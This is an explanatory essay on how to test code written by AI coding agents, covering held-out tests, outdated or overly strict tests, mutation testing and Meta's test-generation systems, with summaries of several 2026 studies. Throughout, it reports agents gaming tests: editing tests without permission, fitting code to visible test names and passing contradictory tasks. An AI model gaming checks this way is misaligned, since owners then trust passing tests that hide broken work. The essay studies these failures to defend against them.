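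The experiments support this reply. In four of the six Claude runs with Microsoft's tests, the library was in use and passed all 222. No Claude run without those tests passed more than 189. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models resubmit after failures raised their average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their pass rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

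In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture when agents had to set up a project, fix an issue and write tests for the fix in one session. A judging system based on another model scored the results by running the code and by reading it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the three jobs together instead of separately, the score for its fixes from running the code rose from 57 to 90 out of 100, while the score from reading it fell from 68 to 61. Part of the rise may come from an easier standard, because in the combined task the judge could run the fix against the agent's own tests. Guan and colleagues report that these were often trivial tests written to pass the agent's own code. Yet the scores for the fixes fell when they removed the test-writing step, which suggests that writing and running tests had been helping.

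### What held-out tests add

A held-out test is one that the agent can't read or get results from while it works. The agent can't fit its code to that test specifically, so a pass is evidence about behavior beyond the visible suite. For example, a fee function that checks only for a total of 80 passes the shop's three tests but fails a held-out test that requires `fee(90, no)` to be 0.

Suppose the owner in the illustrative calculation also has held-out tests that catch 60% of the 70 broken changes. These tests reject 42, leaving 28 broken changes among the remaining 958, or 2.9%. The 60% rate is optimistic, because 40 of the 70 had already passed the visible suite on the first attempt and may be hard for any test to catch.

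The benefit shrinks if the owner sends the failures back to the agent. If agents revise those 42 changes until they pass, and half of the revisions again pass the tests but are still broken, 28 + 21 = 49 of the 1,000 final changes are broken, or 4.9%. The tests used for this feedback are also no longer held out for the next round. An owner who wants an independent check has to have somebody else make the repairs or keep some tests and their results hidden from the agent.

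In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) used hidden tests to check the work of ten current agents on sequences of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. The hidden tests ran after every request, and the agents were not told the results. In 23% to 43% of sequences, depending on the model, the agent broke a hidden test that had previously passed. The broken test usually covered behavior that the same agent had added earlier. Agents decided to submit their work based on their own tests, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

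The researchers then told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one round of repairs. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests with this message, compared with 8% to 30% during the next request without it. These seem to have been real repairs, because later requests failed no more often on the repaired code than on code that had passed all along. But the extra round also broke more of what already worked, raising the share of sequences with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

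More detailed feedback worked better. For two of the models, one round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. But the detail also makes it easier for an agent to fit its code to the tests. In Microsoft's experiment, an agent needed only the test names and results to build a demo around them. An owner therefore has reason to use two sets of tests, one with full feedback to guide repairs and another with no feedback to judge the result.

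A second agent is a poor replacement for the held-out set. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished code without running the hidden tests, seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, hiding the entire existing suite reduced passes on the impossible tasks almost to zero but also lowered performance on the ordinary ones. Letting agents read and run the tests but not change them restored performance on the ordinary tasks. This stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code to fit them. A project that holds out some of its existing tests also has to remove them from the agent's copy of the version history, where the agent could otherwise read them.

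Held-out tests help most when they use the program differently from the visible ones. Another hundred browser tests of the Microsoft demos might all have passed, because the demos contained the behavior. A short program that imported only the library and tried to sort a table would have failed on the run that had no library.

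## When existing tests are wrong, outdated or too strict

Restoring the old suite and holding tests back both protect whatever behavior the tests require, including behavior they require by mistake. The third premise is that the tests are correct and current. If they aren't, the suite may block harmless changes or keep passing after it has stopped checking what matters.

### Four ways a test can mislead an agent

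A test can record a bug. Suppose the shop's terms promise free delivery from 50, but a programmer wrote `total > 50` and then copied the program's answer into a test:

```
assert fee(50, no) is 5      # the terms promise 0
```

An agent told only to keep all tests passing will leave this bug alone. If it rewrites the function correctly from the terms, the test fails, and the easiest way to make it pass is to put the bug back. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of 100 tasks from a newer coding benchmark, describes a real case in flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. An operator meant to check that a value is not in a list instead checked that it was, and a test asserted that "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" is false. The project later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test, so a correct program fails that test.

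A test can also depend on how the program works inside:

```
assert standard_fee is 5     # a variable in the fee code
```

Suppose a test reads a fee from a variable. When an agent moves the fees into a table of rates, the test fails although every customer pays the same as before. The agent will probably keep the old variable to make the test pass. The program then has two copies of the fee, and the test checks the copy that no longer determines what customers pay.

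Sometimes the test was right until the owner asked for something new, such as a non-member fee of 6:

```
assert fee(20, no) is 5      # correct until today
```

Here the agent can't both raise the fee and keep the test as it is. It may edit the test without permission, leave the fee at 5, or charge 5 on a total of exactly 20 and 6 on every other total. A careful agent would stop and ask, but the instruction doesn't require this.

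The last case is a stale test. Suppose the owner lowers the free-delivery limit from 50 to 40. One of the tests added earlier checks the old limit:

```
assert fee(50, no) is 0      # still passes
```

Before the change, this test failed if the limit increased at all. Now a later agent could raise the limit from 40 to as much as 50 and every test would still pass, so an agent told to keep the tests passing would have no reason to look at this one.

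### How well agents find outdated tests

In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the TEBench benchmark from commits in open-source Java projects. They started with 67,670 commits and kept those in which a developer changed both the program and its tests, with a measurable effect on test results or coverage. Further filtering left 314 tasks from 10 projects.

For each commit, they created an intermediate version with the developer's new program and the old tests, and ran the tests on it. The results, together with the developer's own edits to the tests, determined how they classified each task:

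| Type | Old test on the new program | What the developer did | Tasks | Finding the tests (F1) | Updating the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | fails | changed it | 172 | 59.9% | 72.7% |
| Stale | passes | changed it anyway | 207 | 35.8% | 65.0% |
| Missing | does not exist | added one | 199 | 52.9% | 60.7% |

Most tasks involve more than one type, so the counts add up to more than 314. The agents received the intermediate version and had to update the tests. F1 again penalizes both kinds of error, which here are missed tests and needless edits. The last column is a score for the edits themselves, based mainly on how closely they resemble the developer's in wording and coverage.

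The percentages are averages over seven combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. All seven scored an overall F1 between 45.7% and 49.4%, so the choice of agent made little difference. Stale tests were by far the hardest to find but not the hardest to update, because many need only a different assertion.

In one task, a developer of jsoup, a library that reads and prints HTML, changed 12 lines so that certain elements would start on a new line. Three tests failed because the printed text had changed. A fourth, `unwrap`, still passed because it removes line breaks before comparing the text. The developer changed that test to keep the line breaks when comparing.

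Shang and colleagues looked closely at three agents on this task. All three corrected the failing tests, and none touched `unwrap`. Codex first ran one test file, found one failure and fixed it. It then ran the whole suite and found and fixed the other two failures, which were in a different part of the project. It stopped there because all the tests passed and coverage was adequate.

An agent can't find a stale test by fixing failures, because a stale test still passes. Running more of the suite doesn't help, and neither does measuring coverage if the stale test still runs the changed code. The agent has to read the passing test and judge whether it still checks what its author intended.

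The agents in this experiment had more encouragement to do that than most, because they were told that tests might be outdated and that passing was not enough if the tests checked the changed behavior only weakly. An agent told only to keep the tests passing would probably find fewer problems with them.

Listing every test that refers directly to the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, compared with an average of 42% for the agents, but the developer had changed fewer than 2% of the listed tests. Mutation testing can be more useful. After the shop lowers its limit to 40, a mutant with a limit of 41 survives, which shows that no test checks the new limit. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) describes a system that updates a test using surviving mutants, coverage and failures, but somebody has to specify which test is outdated.

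The developers' edits are an imperfect standard for identifying stale tests. A developer may have improved an adequate, passing test while working on nearby code, and TEBench would probably count that test as stale. The low scores for stale tests may therefore partly reflect disagreements about which tests needed changing.

### Tests that reject correct work

A benchmark makes overly strict tests easier to study, because many agents attempt the same task and some solve it differently from the original developer. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of the 138:

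| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests require behavior that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In an example of the first fault, the task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test checks its diagrams. In an example of the second fault, a developer had fixed three problems in a SymPy function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

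OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are one reason a model would fail, so they are probably more common in this sample than in the full set of 500. The finding amounts to about 82 faulty problems, which means at least 16% of the full set is faulty.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, from July 2026, of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. A review by AI agents, with a final human judgment, classed 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers classed 34.1% as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. "Broken" also covers misleading descriptions and tests so weak that they accept incomplete work, so these figures don't measure how many tasks have overly strict tests.

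Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured only whether tests are too strict. They had two AI models read each task's description and fail-to-pass tests and decide whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. The models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. On tasks whose tests were already known to be too strict or sound, the models flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the description.

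Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of them passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since weakening any test lets more patches pass. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

These figures mainly concern tests that developers wrote for a new fix, not a project's older tests. But once a developer merges the fix, its tests join the suite that the next agent inherits. OpenAI attributes the strictness of such tests to their purpose, which is to confirm one particular change. Strict tests have a different effect in an inherited suite, because an agent that can read them can write its code to suit them. On the pylint task, the agent would create a function called `get_annotation` and pass the test, and the owner would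 never learn that the test had ruled out other good designs.

### Rejecting correct patches and accepting wrong ones

A test suite can be too strict and too weak at the same time, so a single quality score doesn't show which faults it has. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two faults separately for tests that agents write. It uses "solution bias" to mean rejecting correct patches because of how they were implemented, and "weak specification" to mean not checking the required behavior thoroughly enough.

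Their benchmark has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches from earlier agent runs, of which 27,749 are correct and 54,830 incorrect according to the official tests. An agent writes tests for an issue, and the researchers run them on the faulty program, on the developers' fix and on every patch for that issue:

| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
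| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at rejecting wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Some of the other half may not have been rejected, because a run that timed out or crashed counted as neither an acceptance nor a rejection. The last column is a demanding measure because the tests must fail on the faulty program, pass on the developers' fix and correctly classify every patch, with about 133 patches per task.

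One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted a patch labeled incorrect and rejected one labeled correct. The task concerned a bug that kept the Caddy web server from starting when its settings listed several network addresses. The test accepted the first patch because it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It rejected the second because it required an error when the list was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests mention. The issue doesn't specify the order either, so an owner might disagree with the first patch's "incorrect" label.

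These were new tests that the agents wrote for difficult issues, so the rates don't describe projects' existing suites. They do show that the number of wrong patches a suite rejects is a poor predictor of how many correct ones it rejects. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected more wrong patches than Kimi K3's and fewer correct ones, so catching more bad patches doesn't have to mean blocking more good ones.

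### What a tighter assertion costs

For a given test, though, tightening an assertion usually means choosing between the two faults. Suppose the shop's checkout page shows a member's delivery fee of 2.00, and a developer is deciding what a test should assert about the page:

| Assertion | The fee becomes 3.00 by mistake | The returns address disappears by mistake | The owner asks for a new heading |
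|---|---|---|---|
| The page shows some fee | pass | pass | pass |
| The page shows a fee of 2.00 | fail | pass | pass |
| The page is identical to a stored copy | fail | fail | fail |

Each test in the table catches a regression that the test above it misses. Moving from the first test to the second has almost no downside, because the second blocks only changes to the fee, which the owner would want to know about. The third test also blocks every change of wording.

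Tests added to strengthen a benchmark can also be too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents a method for generating extra tests that reject wrong patches but are meant to accept any correct one. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers checked their new tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 53 tasks had some tests tied to details of the developers' own patch. They revised or removed those tests. The final suite still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

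When a person makes the change, a test that is too strict is often safer than one that is too loose, because the person can investigate a failing test but may never notice a regression that the tests miss. This argument is weaker when an agent makes the change. An agent told to keep every test passing deals with the failure on its own, perhaps by keeping a useless variable or restoring a bug, and the owner sees only that the tests pass.

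### Naming the tests that may change

The owner can keep strict tests and still learn about these conflicts by stating in the task which tests may change:

```
Raise the delivery fee for non-members from 5 to 6.
You may change test 2. It should assert that fee(20, no) is 6.
Every other test must pass as it stands.
If another test fails and seems wrong, don't edit it.
Report its name, the old and new results, and the words
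in this request that require the difference.
```

This removes the contradiction between raising the fee and keeping test 2. It also gives the agent an alternative to distorting the code to pass a test that records a bug or depends on a variable inside the program. Offering a similar alternative greatly reduced cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. Asking the agent to quote the exact words of the request makes its reason easy to check. In the bug example, no words in the request would justify the edit, so the owner would have to look at the shop's terms and decide.

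Permission to edit tests should be limited to specific, named tests. On TEBench tasks where the developer had changed only one test method, agents changed about 3.6 on average, so an agent told to "update the tests as needed" may well edit tests that didn't need changing.

An owner often can't predict which tests a change will break, as happened in jsoup, where tests failed in a distant part of the project. In that case, the agent can make the change without editing any tests, run the whole suite and give the owner a list of the failures with a reason for each. The owner then approves the test edits one by one.

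Rerunning the saved old suite on the finished program checks whether the agent kept to the agreement. Only test 2 should fail. If it passes, the agent has not raised the fee for that order. Any other failure means the agent made a change that the owner didn't approve.

None of this finds stale tests, so the owner has to ask separately for a list of passing tests that involve the changed behavior, with a note on what each one still checks. For the lower delivery limit, the list should include the test of `fee(50, no)`, and the owner could then ask for tests at 39 and 40. The list will probably be incomplete, given how many stale tests agents missed in TEBench.

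Shang and colleagues included similar rules in TEBench's prompt. They listed which files the agents could change, prohibited changes to the program and asked for a reason for each changed file. But they gave every agent the same prompt, so their results can't show how much such rules help.

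## Strengthening the suite before the agent starts

An agreement about which tests may change protects only the behavior that some test already checks. Before handing over the task, a developer can use mutation testing to find out what else in the affected code needs a test:

1. List the code that the task is likely to touch.
2. Mutate that code and run the existing tests on each mutant.
3. Restate each surviving mutant as something a user might notice.
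4. Ask the owner which of those changes would break behavior worth keeping.
5. Write a test for each one.
6. Run the new tests on the old code and confirm that they pass.
7. Save the strengthened suite and hand over the task.

For the shop's express delivery, the list would include the fee function, the checkout that calls it and the email that shows the result. An agent with read-only access to the project can draft this list. Lines that the tests never run need tests anyway, so there is no need to mutate them.

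The fourth step needs a person who knows the business, because a mutation tool can't tell needed behavior from incidental behavior. Four surviving mutants in the shop's code might lead to these questions:

| What the mutant does | Question for the owner | Answer | Test to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for delivery on a total of exactly 50 | Must that order ship free? | Yes | `fee(50, no)` is 0 |
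| Charges members 3 | Must members with small orders pay 2? | Yes | `fee(20, yes)` is 2 |
| Shortens a debugging message | Does anyone rely on the message? | No | none |
| Makes the checkout offer two delivery options | Must there be only one? | No, express will be the second | none |

A test for the debugging message would over-specify the required behavior. A test that requires a single delivery option would fail once the agent completed its task.

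A language model can write the tests, but it does better when given the list of surviving mutants than when asked for high coverage. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Java function for which a model's tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants. For another function, which checks dates, models usually tried impossible days such as 0 and ordinary days later in the month, so their tests missed a mutant that rejects the first of April. When the prompt listed the mutants, one run of the paper's method produced 13 tests that killed 70% of the function's 30 mutants.

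Running the new tests on the old code filters out the ones that don't work. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) generated suites for 100 Python classes with ten model configurations. The suites that ran properly killed 90% to 96% of the mutants on average, depending on the configuration, but how often suites ran at all varied greatly. Suites written by people ran more reliably.

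A new test can also fail because the old code has a bug, and the owner can then decide whether to fix the bug before the agent starts. Each new test should fail on the mutant that prompted it, or it adds no protection against that change. The owner may keep some of the new tests from the agent as held-out tests.

### Why the old program has to set the expected results

An agent could write its tests after finishing the change, but they might then describe the changed program. Take the version of the fee function that mistakenly gives members free standard delivery from 30. If a test writer runs `fee(40, yes)` and records the answer, the result depends on which program it runs:

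```
assert fee(40, yes) is 2     # recorded from the old program
assert fee(40, yes) is 0     # recorded from the edited program
```

Only the first test exposes the mistake.

Tools that generate tests often use an existing program as the standard for correct behavior, so their tests can preserve its bugs. Chang and colleagues' AdverTest, for example, assumes that the program it receives has no bugs. That suits an owner who wants to preserve old behavior, as long as the tool receives the old program and not the agent's version. A test writer can avoid relying on a program by working from written requirements, but owners have rarely written down everything they need to keep.

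### Meta's tests for particular concerns

Meta has automated much of this procedure in ACH, the system described in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*. It starts from a written concern, such as a description of a past privacy fault, and looks for places in Meta's Android apps where a similar fault would go unnoticed. Three agents, all running Llama 3.1 70B, share the work:

- The fault maker rewrites a class (a unit of code that groups related functions) so that it contains a bug like the one described. ACH keeps the mutant only if it compiles and passes every existing test for that class.
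- The equivalence detector compares the mutant with the original and rejects it if the two seem to behave the same.
- The test writer adds tests that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

ACH then runs the tests to confirm both results. In late 2024 it went through 10,795 classes:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mutants generated | 31,677 |
| Compiled and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
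| Judged not equivalent | 4,660 |
| Tests produced | 571 |

Almost half of these tests (277) added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded them. ACH's tests killed 15% of the mutants, compared with 2.4% for an earlier Meta tool that writes tests to raise coverage. Writing tests for specific faults therefore caught many more of them, but most still went undetected.

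In 93 of a sample of 381 mutants, the fault maker had only added a comment, which sometimes described a bug that wasn't there. Such comments could mislead the equivalence detector into treating identical programs as different. By itself, the detector found only 47% of the equivalent mutants, and 79% of those it labeled equivalent really were. Deleting the added comments and discarding identical copies raised these figures to 96% and 95%, respectively.

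Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests during two events in December 2024 and accepted 140 (73%). Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 and WhatsApp's accepted 50 of 91, a gap that may come from differences in team culture. The engineers judged only 36% of the tests possibly or definitely relevant to privacy, but accepted many others because those tests covered non-trivial code or a tricky case. Engineers' acceptance of the tests is weaker evidence of their value than a count of the regressions the tests later caught.

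### Tests meant to fail on a single change

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls ACH's tests "hardening tests" because they pass today and protect against future faults. Meta has since built a system that generates "catching tests", which pass on the old program and fail on one proposed change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to generate them.

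One method treats the proposed change as if it were a mutant and asks a model for tests that tell it apart from the old program. The other first infers what the change is for, from its code, title and summary, and lists ways in which an attempt to do that might go wrong. It turns each risk into a mutant of the old program, writes tests that kill those mutants, and runs the tests on the real change. Becker and colleagues compared both methods with two tools that knew nothing about the change:

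| Method | Tests | Tests that failed only on the new version | Changes with at least one such failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tests of the old program | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| ACH | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Mutants based on the change's purpose | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

A failure means only that the behavior changed, and programmers usually change behavior on purpose. Nearly all of the failures were therefore false alarms. Language models and fixed rules helped filter them and reduced the amount people had to review by about 70%.

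After this screening, the team asked 41 engineers whether a particular change in behavior was intended. Eight confirmed a real fault, and the other 33 cases (80%) count as false alarms. According to Becker and colleagues, four of the eight faults would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers needed a few minutes at most to dismiss a false alarm, because the message described the changed behavior in plain words and they didn't have to read a test.

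Under some of the rules, a failure counted as more suspicious if existing behavior had changed when the edit was supposed only to refactor the code or add something new. These rules apply directly to delegated work, because owners who tell an agent to keep the tests passing are often asking for this kind of edit.

Meta's system also shows that a test written by a tool after the edit can protect old behavior, as long as its expected result comes from the old program. Writing the tests before the edit has the added benefit of letting the agent see failures and fix its mistakes while it works.

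### A measured gain from hardening, and some faulty instruments

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measures how much a test suite improves when a model writes tests for its surviving mutants. Otterson published the plan for the main experiment before running it, which limits how far the analysis could have been adjusted to suit the results.

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five separate test suites for each of four Python modules. Otterson froze each suite and continued from it in three ways: with no further tests, with Claude Sonnet 5 as critic, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as critic. The critic received the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. The software discarded any test that failed on the original program and counted kills by running the tests, so no model judged another model's work.

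The Claude critic killed an average of 78% of the survivors, with an uncertainty interval from 59% to 94%. The average ranged from 50% in one module to 99% in another. Across all 20 starting suites, the costs were:

| Critic | Additional mutants killed | Cost | Cost per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 457 | $11.14 | 2.4 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 523 | $2.01 | 0.4 cents |

The GPT critic's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. Of the 66 extra mutants it killed, 39 came from a single case in which the software rejected two of Claude's replies, one for its format and the other for reaching the length limit.

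The same kind of limit had ruined an earlier experiment by cutting off Claude's longer replies without warning. The software rejected the incomplete tests and recorded no kills for them. As a result, GPT appeared to kill 217 mutants that Claude missed, while Claude appeared to kill none that GPT missed. Otterson raised the limit and reran the affected cases, losing one module to a technical fault, and GPT's lead fell to 5 mutants. None of the automatic checks had detected the problem, which was discovered only when a reviewer asked why those replies had failed.

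Otterson discloses other faults. A crash made every mutant appear to have survived, and a configuration error kept new tests from running. The first experiment also started each method from its own initial suite, although initial suites can vary widely by chance. In the second experiment, five initial suites for the same module killed between 29 and 45 of its 69 mutants.

A developer following the procedure above could run into similar problems. One precaution is to plant a fault that a new test is certain to detect and check that the tool reports it as killed. Another is to run new tests several times. Otterson ran each test twice on the original code, but a test that randomly fails one time in three still passes both runs with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

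The experiment was small, and two of the four modules came from Otterson's own projects. Otterson removed all the existing tests from the other two, so their results show how much a critic improves a suite the model wrote itself rather than one it inherited. Otterson also discloses that an AI assistant drafted the paper from the recorded results.

### Tests that agents write during the task

If writing tests is so cheap and kills so many mutants, telling agents to write more of them might seem an obvious improvement. Chen and colleagues tried this by changing the prompts of four models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They asked two models to write at least one new test file per task and told the other two not to write any:

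| Model | Instruction | Tasks in which test writing started or stopped | Solved before | Solved after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 322 started | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 185 started | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 342 stopped | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 376 stopped | 300 | 291 | −33% |

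Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant. The two models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks, so the tests may have helped a little, but writing them accounted for a large part of the cost.

These results are compatible with Otterson's because the tests serve different purposes. A test that helps an agent solve a task gives it information about the problem. Such a test can just print a value, and the agent can delete it afterwards. GPT-5.2 evidently got enough of this information in other ways.

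A test that protects old behavior doesn't contribute to the solution if the agent breaks nothing. It becomes useful when a change breaks that behavior, perhaps months later, so it needs a precise assertion and has to stay in the suite. Chen and colleagues' measure couldn't show that benefit, because SWE-bench grades one change at a time and doesn't run the agent's tests on anyone's later work.

Neither study measured whether agents break less existing behavior after someone strengthens the suite. The case for strengthening it rests on the imperfect link between killing mutants and catching real faults. Still, the owner has more reason to add protective tests before the task than to require a set number of new tests during it.

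### What more tests leave open

Mutation testing starts from existing code, so it can miss a rule that an agent might add by mistake. Property-based testing can reach some of these cases. Instead of giving one input and one result, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool tries many inputs. The shop might require that the fee never rises as the total rises:

```
for many random totals a and b, with a <= b:
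    for member in [yes, no]:
        assert fee(b, member) <= fee(a, member)
```

This test would catch the program that gives free delivery only when the total is exactly 80, because the fee jumps back to 5 at 81. But the version with free delivery for members from 30 satisfies the rule:

| Member's total | Original fee | Fee in the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 to 49 | 2 | 0 |
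| 50 or more | 0 | 0 |

The faulty fee falls earlier than it should, but the test will pass whatever random totals are used, because the fee never rises and non-members pay the same as before.

If the task isn't supposed to change standard fees, a stronger property to test is that the new function agrees with a saved copy of the old one. For totals from 0 to 1,000, the faulty version gives a different answer on 20 of the 2,002 possible calls. A test that tries 100 random calls has about a 63% chance of hitting at least one of those 20, and 500 calls raise the chance to over 99%. The tool could also try all 2,002.

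Some requirements are hard to express as assertions. A test that the checkout responds within a second may fail because the test machine is busy. A test that a page is still easy to read would need a person or another model to judge it. A test for the ban on logging customers' addresses can search only the logs from the situations it tries.

Every added test also takes time to run. If a developer adds 300 tests that take a tenth of a second each, a full run takes 30 seconds longer, and an agent that runs the suite 20 times spends another ten minutes on the task.

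The tests also need upkeep. Becker and colleagues estimate that a hardening test fails on roughly 1% of the changes it is run on. If the shop had 50 such tests for its delivery code, they would produce about one failure for every two changes to that code, although several tests would often fail together. Many of these failures would come from changes the owner wanted, and somebody would have to examine each failure and update the test.
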